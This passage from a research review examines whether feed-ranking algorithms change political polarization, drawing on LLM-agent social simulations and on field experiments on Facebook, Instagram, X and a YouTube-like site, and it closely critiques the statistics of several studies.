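The bridging feed had the opposite effects. It ranked posts by their text, whereas the bridging feed of 2023 counted likes. Extreme users lost most of their advantage, presumably because partisan posts scored lower for empathy and reasoning. But a small set of high-scoring posts took up much of the attention, which slightly increased inequality. The share of ties that crossed party lines rose from about 8% to 13%. This improvement is tentative because one of the five baseline runs also reached 13% (an E-I index of −0.74).

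Larooij and Törnberg conclude that segregation, inequality and the influence of extreme users can arise without any recommendation algorithm. However, half of each baseline feed consisted of popular posts from strangers, which is a simple form of engagement-based ranking. The chronological condition is a better test of the claim. Segregation persisted in that condition, but much of the inequality disappeared, so ranking probably caused a large part of the inequality.

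All of these outcomes describe who follows and reposts whom. The personas never change, so an agent described as hating Republicans still has that description in its prompt after 10,000 steps, whatever it has read. The simulation therefore can't show whether a feed would change affective polarization. Larooij and Törnberg made the interventions more drastic than a company plausibly would, and they treat the effects as upper bounds. The effects are upper bounds only if the agents respond at least as strongly as people do.

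### Simulations in which opinions change

*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) simulates agents whose opinions can change. Each of the 100 agents has an opinion about remote work, on an 11-step scale from −1 to 1, and is connected to about five others. At each of 200 steps, one agent writes a post, and the language model chooses an updated opinion for every agent that receives the post.

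Without recommendations, a post reached only its author's connections. One kind of recommendation added 200 permanent connections at the start, and another showed each post to four extra agents. For each kind, the researchers tried favouring agents with many shared connections and, separately, agents who were close in the network and had similar opinions.

In simulations by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, the variance of opinions ended at 0.64 on average without recommendations, and recommendations raised it by 0.05 to 0.12. But recommendations also gave each post more readers, and when the researchers compared runs after the same number of readings, the increases in variance shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. They didn't test a recommender that chose agents at random or favoured opponents, so it is hard to tell how much the similarity of the recommended agents mattered.

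The prompt also shaped the outcome. It contains a written rule for influence, under which a post may reinforce the reader's view, persuade the reader or provoke pushback, and it describes when each is likely. Like biased assimilation and repulsion in rule-based models, this rule allows agents to become more extreme. After a post from the opposing side, agents moved further towards their own side in 27–40% of cases, depending on the model. By contrast, the Dutch students whom Takács and colleagues tested tended to move towards opposing opinions.

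The agents did respond to tone, which a rule based only on distance would not account for. When the researchers added a dismissive sentence to a post, disagreeing readers' average shift towards its author fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports 991 simulations, nearly all with 100 agents, in which the agents' levels of five personality traits were varied: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The program privately asked agents for their opinions on topics such as gun control and immigration, on a scale from −3 to 3.

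When the agents had nearly identical personalities, the variance of their opinions fell from 1.26 to about 0.5, so by that measure these populations were less polarized. But the share of replies between agents on opposing sides also fell, from about 17% to 4%, and the network became more segregated. Bin Tareaf calls the result a consensual echo chamber.

The effect of a personality trait could also reverse depending on the agents' other traits. Raising openness increased the variance from 0.53 to 1.38 among disagreeable agents but reduced it from 0.97 to 0.44 among agreeable ones. A ranking change might likewise have opposite effects in two simulated populations, but Bin Tareaf did not test this. He did rerun ten conditions with a feed that didn't prioritize like-minded posts. The personality effects barely changed, and 33 of 36 kept their direction.

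### Which conclusions survive a new model or prompt?

The broad patterns have held with some other language models. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their baseline with a Llama model and a DeepSeek model and got broadly the same results. They apparently tested the six interventions only with GPT-4o-mini, so the comparison between feeds depends on that model. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tried three models and found that recommendations increased polarization in most of the settings they tested.

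More specific findings have been less consistent across models. After Bin Tareaf excluded two models whose agents did not take on their assigned personalities clearly enough, the interaction between openness and agreeableness appeared in three of the remaining four. But when he switched from a Llama model to a Qwen model, the effects of single traits kept their direction only about as often as chance would predict.

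Other studies support the same conclusion. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), the same procedures led to consensus with some models and to lasting or growing division with others. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports that replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen changed both the kinds and the amount of polarization. Adding agents may not help. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), success in reproducing known social effects varied with the model and with minor wording changes, but not significantly with the number of agents. Giving the model background information, including material about the classic studies, didn't help either.

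The most relevant test of prompts uses the platform that Larooij and Törnberg built. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Törnberg and two colleagues left the platform unchanged but removed partisan details from the agents' personas in three stages: first the lists of loves and hates, then the party, then the past vote. The agents kept their ideology and the issues they cared about. With full personas, almost no ties connected agents from different parties. After all three kinds of detail were removed, the share of cross-party ties approached the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among American state legislators on Twitter.

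A few lines of text therefore changed segregation more than any of the six interventions had. Removing the same lines from the public biographies made little difference, consistent with the earlier result for hiding biographies. No version of the personas matched all the human data. Removing the loves and hates reduced the agents' thermometer gap to that of the survey respondents but left the network as segregated as before. When Democratic agents followed Republicans at a realistic rate, the thermometer gap was too small.

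Even the layout of a prompt can change a simulation's results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers wrote the same persona either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower when the persona was a list. The difference was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2, so a test on DeepSeek alone would have missed the other models' sensitivity to layout.

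Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54% to 57%, while changing how much the agents remembered had no significant effect. A longer feed might affect people too, so sensitivity to feed size isn't necessarily an error, but sensitivity to bullet points is harder to defend. A team that uses simulated users to choose a policy automatically, as in *PolicySim* (2026), risks optimizing for such quirks.

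### How the agents differ from people

Models trained as assistants often drift towards consensus, and they also do so on simulated social media. Barolo cites two studies in which agents came to agree instead of sustaining the conflict that social media is known for. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the model that it didn't need to be polite, balanced or agreeable.

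This drift seems to contradict the extreme segregation on Larooij and Törnberg's platform. The personas probably explain the difference. With a brief persona, the model's tendency to agree has more influence, whereas a list of hatreds pushes every choice in a partisan direction. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* also found polarization only when agents had committed personas or identities. The same technique can therefore produce too much agreement or too much division, depending on the personas.

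Safety training may also affect what agents share. Liu and colleagues found that false news got no more engagement than true news in their simulation, whereas earlier research on people had found that false news spreads faster. They suggest that models avoid posts they are unsure about and that training discourages them from spreading harmful content. In the same study, 204 people and 204 agents with matching personas reacted to 30 posts, and the average numbers of likes and comments did not differ significantly between the two groups. Realistic averages on a fixed set of posts apparently don't guarantee that news will spread realistically.

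The agents also vary too little. Bin Tareaf had to discard a question asking his agents to estimate the population of Kenya because they all gave exactly the same answer. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, all Democratic agents with full personas described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and all Republican agents said the same of Democrats. A simulated population can have a realistic average even when the members of each party are too alike and the parties are too far apart. If a new feed mainly affects a small, unusual group of users, such a population may not include them.

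The same paper suggests a reason for these stereotypes. Surveys often record people's views on many political subjects but not how much they care about them. When an answer is added to a persona, the model treats it as a constant instruction. Someone who dislikes a politician but mostly reads about gardening is then represented by an agent that acts on the dislike in every choice. Törnberg and colleagues had partly avoided this in 2023 by leaving politics out of the personas of respondents who never discussed it on social media. Adding unrelated interests doesn't seem to be enough to fix the problem. When the 2026 team told half the agents that they loved soccer and half that they hated it, political segregation stayed the same.

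Asking the agents to explain their actions may not reveal what went wrong. Liu and colleagues found that agents' stated reasons often did not match their actions. For example, when agents ignored a post, 78% of the reasons they gave were positive in tone.

Finally, reordering the options in a prompt can change a language model's decisions, according to earlier work cited by Ye and colleagues. This complicates studies of ranking, because the order of posts is part of what the researcher wants to test. People also favour the top of a list, but a model may do so more or less strongly, or may favour the last item instead. A researcher could estimate this bias by showing the model the same ten posts in shuffled order and comparing its choices with those of people who saw the same lists.

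## What happens when a platform's ranking is switched off, switched on or slanted?

In the experiments so far, switching off a platform's ranking changed what people saw and how much time they spent there, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. In the one experiment that tried it, switching the ranking on moved some opinions slightly to the right. Neither change had a detectable effect on affective polarization.

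Most of these results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people are spread around the average. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. A 95% confidence interval is a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, the experiment has not detected an effect, but the true effect could still be anywhere in the range. A narrow interval around zero is therefore much better evidence of a negligible effect than a wide interval is.

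### Three changes to Facebook and Instagram

For the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments with consenting users. Meta could refuse a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not block the findings. In July 2023, the team published three experiments, each lasting about three months.

One of them replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed. It covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Participants who kept the usual ranking spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user in the US, while those with the chronological feed spent only 37% more, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research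 Election Study* (2023). The switch therefore cut time use by about a fifth. It also changed the mix of posts:

| Type of content | Average share on Facebook | Change with chronological feed | Average share on Instagram | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

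The changes are relative, so an increase of 68.8% takes untrustworthy content on Facebook from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%. Facebook users also saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a commentary on the Meta studies, points out that Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. This result, from the supplementary material, is evidence against the idea of a filter bubble.

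None of this detectably changed participants' positions on issues, their feelings about the parties or their political knowledge.

A second experiment removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of about 23,000 Facebook users. Political news in their feeds fell by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. They clicked and reacted less. Again, political attitudes did not detectably change, but participants knew less about the news. Andrew Guess, a lead author, told Princeton SPIA that more reshared content comes from trustworthy than untrustworthy sources, so removing all of it left people less informed. The loss of knowledge is clear within the sample, but according to a summary of *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), it may not generalize to all users.

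The third experiment tests the filter bubble idea most directly. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For half of them, Facebook moved down every post from friends, groups and Pages that shared the user's political leaning, whether or not the post was about politics. The researchers used the strongest demotion that would not leave some feeds nearly empty.

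Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treated group saw. On a typical day, that meant 143 of 267 posts for the control group and 92 of 255 for the treated group. The share from sources on the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the share from politically neutral sources rose more, from 25.6% to 35.9%. The treated group also saw slightly less uncivil content (2.81% of views instead of 3.15%). They spent about as much time on Facebook as before and were more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change.

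Nyhan and colleagues had chosen eight measures of attitudes in advance, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 on any of them. For affective polarization, the sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.019. The largest estimate, 0.056, was towards slightly more one-sided votes and views of the candidates. None of 272 comparisons between subgroups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

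This may partly be because the feeds contained little politics to begin with. If political posts made up 13.5% of these feeds too, participants saw about 36 a day, and the treatment replaced roughly six like-minded ones. People also hear about politics from television, friends and other websites. Nyhan and colleagues add that opinions may be especially hard to shift during a bitter presidential campaign.

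In their data on all US adults who used Facebook at least monthly, the median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from politically opposed sources. About one user in five got more than 75% from like-minded sources. These figures describe who posted the content, since the classifier labeled sources by their own politics or their audience's and did not analyze the posts.

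### Was the control feed normal?

Facebook changed its usual ranking during these experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency changes around the election to limit false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues, who ran the chronological feed experiment, did not report these changes. Their experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily adjusted to limit such claims.

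The criticism mainly concerns untrustworthy content. In the original study, the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less of it than the chronological feed, which is equivalent to the 68.8% increase when moving from the algorithmic to the chronological feed. Using separate data on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March 2021. They argue that the temporary changes may account for a considerable part of the original difference.

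As a rough calculation, if the emergency changes had reduced untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them the algorithmic feed would have contained about 22% less of it than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. The drop began about 40 days into the 90-day experiment, so the correction should be smaller. But election misinformation may have surged at the same time, in which case the changes reduced untrustworthy content by more than 24%. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted all posts by users with two or more misinformation reports, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to poorly rated news sites. The algorithm probably did reduce exposure to untrustworthy content, but by less in ordinary times than the published 41% implies.

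Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues quote this caveat but consider it insufficient, because the control condition changed partway through. Their objection could also apply to the results on attitudes. If the normal algorithm is more polarizing than the emergency version, comparing the chronological feed with the normal algorithm might have revealed a benefit that this experiment missed, but no one has shown that this happened.

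The experiment on like-minded sources ran over the same dates. Its main comparison looks more reliable, though, because the control group's share of like-minded content stayed stable throughout and the treatment reduced that share by a third.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments could only remove the ranking for people who already had it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both switching the ranking on and switching it off. X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed in 2023, so the researchers could run the experiment without X's cooperation by paying people to stay on one setting.

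They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, and 4,965 completed the study between July and September 2023. At the start, 3,759 of them used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 1,206 used the chronological one. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. To measure the effect of switching the algorithm on, they compared chronological users who moved to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed on the chronological one. To measure the effect of switching it off, they compared algorithmic users who moved to the chronological feed with those who didn't.

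The results below are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Positive numbers for attitudes mean more conservative views. Intervals marked "about" are derived from the published P values.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 (about −0.01 to 0.08) |
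| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 (about −0.04 to 0.05) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 (about −0.03 to 0.06) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (about −0.04 to 0.03) | 0.00 (about −0.03 to 0.03) |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, about 25% of those switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those switched were also more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively (41% compared with 33%). The algorithm also made people more likely to prioritize inflation, immigration and crime, which Republicans tend to consider important.

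If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, combined attitudes should have shifted by about −0.12. The interval for switching off excludes any shift close to that size, so the difference in size between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the estimate for switching on comes from only 1,206 people.

The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, although Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. If the pattern is real, the algorithm pushed the parties further apart on policy (ideological polarization) without making them dislike each other more (affective polarization). The measure of affective polarization covers only 3,337 participants, about as many as there were Democrats and Republicans combined, so it probably leaves out the independents.

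### Why switching off might not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It shows users posts from conservative activists, and users follow some of them, so the activists' posts then appear in the chronological feed as well. Someone who has used the algorithm for years already follows such activists. Switching it off reorders the feed and removes posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, but the activists' posts remain.

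A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Political activists wrote 27.3% of posts on the algorithmic feed and 21.5% on the chronological one, while news organizations wrote 11.3% and 26.7%. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The difference was smaller for liberal posts, which made up 33.0% and 32.0%.

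The researchers collected lists of followed accounts from 2,387 participants who gave permission. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people who were switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They detected no change in the following of liberal accounts, or in whom people followed after the algorithm was switched off.

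The third step is the most important. The extension could show what a person's chronological feed would contain even while that person was using the algorithm. In this feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for people switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed chronological (interval 2.6 to 15.5). The ranking itself can't explain this difference, because both groups' feeds were chronological. There was no such difference before the experiment.

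The final attitudes fit this explanation too. After seven weeks on the algorithm, 41% of the former chronological users viewed Zelensky negatively, about the same share as among people who had been on it all along. Experiments in which people quit a platform offer some indirect support, since people who quit also stop seeing the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which quitting Facebook reduced political polarization.

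However, the experiment did not test the whole sequence. No one had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the researchers infer persistence from people who had been using it beforehand. They also did not assign anyone to follow particular accounts, so people may have followed conservative activists because the algorithm's posts had already moved their views to the right. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and most had probably started on the algorithm, which leaves a small group for the test of chronological feeds.

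The two sets of users may also have differed from the start. People on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other and got similar results. They also found that the effect did not depend on how likely someone with a given background was to have chosen the chronological feed. These checks cover only the traits the researchers measured. For example, a person who dislikes being steered by an algorithm might both avoid the algorithmic feed and react to it differently.

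This choice also limits the result to people who had previously turned the algorithm down. Seven weeks of it affected them, but the effect on someone opening their first account could be larger or smaller. The rightward direction may also be specific to X in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump. With another owner or algorithm, the same process could move people left, or in both directions at once.

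If the explanation is correct, the Meta experiments may have found no effect on attitudes because the algorithms had already influenced participants' attitudes years earlier. Participants had used the algorithms before the experiments, and they kept their friends, groups and followed Pages when their feeds changed. The results are also consistent with the algorithms having no influence.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

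In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested filter bubbles by building a website that looked like YouTube and filling it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments between 2021 and 2024. The website was a less natural setting than a platform people already use, but it gave the researchers full control over the recommendations.

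In the first three experiments, participants completed a survey and returned about a week later to watch five videos. Liberals and conservatives began with a video they were likely to agree with, while the researchers randomly assigned moderates a liberal or conservative one. Participants then chose each later video from four recommendations. Some got balanced recommendations, with two videos from the same side as the one they had just watched and two from the other side. The rest got slanted recommendations, with three from the same side and one from the other. Everyone then answered questions about the issue, scored from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

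The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. With slanted recommendations, moderates who began with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer in the experiment with a YouGov sample, and moderates who began with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes earlier in the gun control experiment. These are large differences for a session that lasted 23 minutes on average.

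Opinions moved much less. Most effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, in experiments large enough to detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04 on the scale. The two exceptions both came from the YouGov sample. Slanted recommendations shifted conservatives 0.03 in the conservative direction on the minimum wage, and shifted moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 in that direction. There were no consistent effects on affective polarization or trust in the media.

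The fourth experiment tested the idea of a rabbit hole, in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. The 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of minimum wage videos that either became more extreme or stayed at one level. Increasing extremity made no detectable difference. Moderates did respond to whether the whole sequence was liberal or conservative, so the videos could persuade people. The researchers also found no rabbit hole in the real recommendations they had collected from YouTube, where extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

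Liu, Hu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted to those who claim that algorithms polarize people. This seems fair for a single session, but the slant was a weaker treatment than it sounds. Participants made at most four choices, so a difference of 6 to 12 percentage points is only a quarter to half of a video per person, probably too little to change many minds. Changing the opening video did shift some moderates, but this comparison doesn't settle the question, because that change replaces a whole video and can also influence what people choose next.

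The experiments also used YouTube recommendations that were not personalized to viewing history. A real user who has watched political videos for a year might get more one-sided recommendations, and would have had that year to respond to them.

### What the intervals rule out

Together, these results rule out large average effects over a few weeks or months. For example, Nyhan and colleagues' result would contradict a simulation that predicted a 0.3 standard deviation drop in affective polarization from cutting like-minded content on Facebook by a third for three months. A forecast that turning off X's algorithm for seven weeks would move its existing users 0.1 standard deviations to the left would also be wrong, at least for 2023.

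Small effects remain possible. If people's gaps on the feeling thermometer have a standard deviation of 40 degrees, the interval for switching on X's algorithm allows affective polarization to change by up to about 1.5 degrees in either direction. The Facebook experiment was more sensitive and could have detected a change of about 0.8 degrees. Effects smaller than either might still matter to a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

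A small average effect can also include larger changes in a few people. If 5% of users became more extreme by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations, within the limits that Nyhan and colleagues set for most of their measures. They looked for vulnerable subgroups and found none, but they could only compare groups defined by traits they had measured.

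The results don't show what would happen if Facebook made feeds more one-sided. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because they thought increasing it would be unethical, and they note that the two changes might not have equal and opposite effects. The asymmetry on X gives this concern some empirical support. The experiments also provide little evidence about effects that build up over years or spread to people outside the treatment group.

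Finally, most of these changes altered the order, source or slant of political content without singling out the posts most likely to make people angry at the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that reranking such posts on X could change affective polarization.

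## What happens when researchers re-rank feeds by the content of posts?

When researchers pushed hostile political posts down people's feeds on X, those people felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party after a week. A longer experiment that tested five other rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X found a smaller effect. Both experiments selected or sorted posts mainly by content, while the Meta experiments sorted them by date or source.

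### How a browser extension re-ranks a feed

When a participant opens X in a web browser, the page requests a batch of posts from the company's servers. A browser extension, a small program the participant has installed, can intercept that batch before it appears and send it to the researchers' own server. There, a classifier (a program that labels or scores text) rates each post. The server then reorders the posts and returns them, and the page displays them as usual. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to this method. In the version that Stray and colleagues built, the server could also delete posts and add new ones.

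Re-ranking posts takes time, and a slow feed might itself change how people use a site. Stray and colleagues therefore also sent the control group's posts through the re-ranking server, which returned them in their original order after the same half-second delay.

Researchers can re-rank feeds with a browser extension without a platform's cooperation, but they get only the posts that the platform has already picked for each user, so any extra posts have to come from elsewhere. The extension also can't change feeds in phone apps. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, but the extension still recorded only about 8.5 minutes of active use a day across the three platforms.

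### Hostile posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used the method on 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

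A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes that earlier research had treated as threats to democracy:

- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to bipartisanship
- social distrust
- social distance
- biased evaluation of politicized facts

A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile.

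Participants saw unaltered feeds for the first three of the ten days. For the next seven, the extension changed the treated groups' feeds in two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one experiment, with 727 participants, it moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 participants, it inserted extra hostile posts that were in line with the user's own politics and taken from other participants' feeds. Hostile posts had made up 10.6% of what participants saw. The first treatment cut exposure to them by 91% relative to the control group, and the second raised it by 23%.

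The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did (0.17 to 4.79). The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Both intervals come close to zero, but the two experiments had separate control groups and consistent results, so chance is a less likely explanation for both results together than for either alone.

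The matching effect sizes are slightly odd, because the first treatment changed exposure about four times as much as the second. If feelings changed in proportion to the number of hostile posts, the second effect should have been about half a degree. That value is within the second estimate's interval, so the experiments can't show how the effect grows with the change in exposure.

The effects on warmth were slightly larger in short surveys inside the feed (3.24 degrees warmer and 2.56 degrees colder). Anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 in those surveys, but the final survey detected no change in emotions. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes.

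Most participants (74%) reported no impact on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team had avoided removing posts because of concerns about censorship.

The participants were not typical users. Piccardi and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the people they screened because their feeds were less than 5% political, and the average participant's feed was 32% political. It is also unknown whether the effects last, as Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*.

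### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested other rankings on more platforms and for longer. Stray and colleagues chose three algorithms from a competition they ran and added two of their own.

The first of their own, Uprank Bridging, sorted posts and comments by the average of six classifier scores, for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The second, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracted points for hostile traits:

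$$\text{score}=B-\tfrac{1}{2}P-\tfrac{1}{2}T$$

Here $B$ is the average from the first ranking. $P$ covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. $T$ is the average for toxicity, identity attacks, insults and threats. Suppose a compassionate but furious post has $B=0.5$, $P=0.6$ and $T=0.2$, and a milder one has $B=0.4$, $P=0.2$ and $T=0.1$. Uprank Bridging puts the furious post first, by 0.5 to 0.4. After the subtraction, the furious post scores 0.10 and the milder one 0.25, so the milder one comes first. On average, each ranking moved posts by about 15 places in a batch of 50.

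The three competition entries brought in new posts:

- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that ran against party stereotypes, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model rated at least 3 out of 5 for both the average Republican and the average Democrat. Stray and colleagues did not systematically validate these ratings.
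- **Add News** removed nothing and inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed, on topics similar to those the user already saw.

The extension randomly assigned two-sevenths of users to the control group and one-seventh to each new ranking. The final sample was 9,386 people. They took a survey when they joined, and Stray and colleagues invited them to take two more, one just before the November 2024 election and one just before the January inauguration. The experiment ran for six months, but the new rankings started between early September and late October, so people had had their new feeds for about three to four months by the last survey.

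To estimate effects on survey answers, the researchers used this model:

$$Y_{it}=\alpha_i+\delta_t+\beta D_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is person $i$'s answer in survey $t$, $\alpha_i$ is that person's usual level, $\delta_t$ is the shift shared by everyone in that survey, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what is left over. $D_{it}$ is 1 once the person has a new ranking and 0 otherwise. The treatment effect, $\beta$, is how much more the treated people changed than the control group did.

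### What changed and what didn't

Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group. The measure combined feeling thermometers for both parties with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each. On the thermometers alone, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees.

Effects in bold in the table are statistically significant at the 5% level. The platform columns show changes in active minutes per day.

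| Ranking | Affective polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **−0.22** | **+0.48** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | −0.14 | **+0.36** |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | −0.04 | +0.19 |
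| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | **−0.51** |
| All five, as published | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **−0.20** | **+0.32** |

The user experience score came from four questions about whether, in the previous two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, experienced something that affected them negatively or seen content they considered bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news lowers people's mood and that people find posts contradicting their preconceptions unpleasant. They also suggest that both rankings replaced political posts that users valued, but Add News didn't replace any posts, so this can't explain its result.

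The experiment detected no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or news knowledge. For well-being, the interval is roughly −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations, so a sizeable effect is unlikely. The interval for news knowledge is wider, at about −0.11 to 0.07. Add News, which its designers expected to increase knowledge, had a slightly negative estimated effect on it (−0.09, not significant).

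### Numbers that don't quite match

The 1.5-degree change on the thermometer is significant only at the 10% level, with an interval of about −3.0 to 0.1 degrees. The paper's abstract mentions this change alongside a result that is significant at the 5% level, but that result is for the combined measure.

The figures for time spent have a bigger problem, because the published averages for all five rankings are almost identical to those for the two Uprank Bridging arms combined, even though the five-ranking averages use nearly twice as much data. The five-ranking averages also don't look like averages of the five rows above. The simple averages of those rows are +0.13 minutes for X, −0.29 for Facebook and −0.12 for Reddit, while the published figures are +0.32, −0.37 and −0.20.

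The statistical model may be the cause. For time spent, it compares users with the same enrollment date, calendar day and number of days in treatment. The researchers assigned the control group a start date based on the earliest ranking, in September, so the three rankings that started in October may have had almost no matching control users. If so, they contributed almost nothing to the pooled estimate. Whatever the cause, the headline figures for time spent probably describe only two rankings.

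The results also depend on the choice of measure. Beknazar-Yuzbashev's preregistration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), was filed before the treatments began and named active time summed across the three platforms as a primary outcome. That total fell by 0.19 minutes a day, about 2%, which was not significant at the 5% level. This supports the claim that companies can adopt such rankings without losing much use. But Diverse Approval significantly reduced total time, by 0.30 minutes, so the claim doesn't hold equally for every ranking.

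The unit of the polarization result is also unclear. The thermometer gap changed by 1.48 degrees, or 0.042 standard deviations, and the friendship measure changed by 0.034. The combination of the two changed by only 0.027, which is strange because that is less than either part. The figures are consistent with an average of standardized answers that the researchers didn't rescale afterwards. If so, the effect in true standard deviations is somewhat larger than the published figure.

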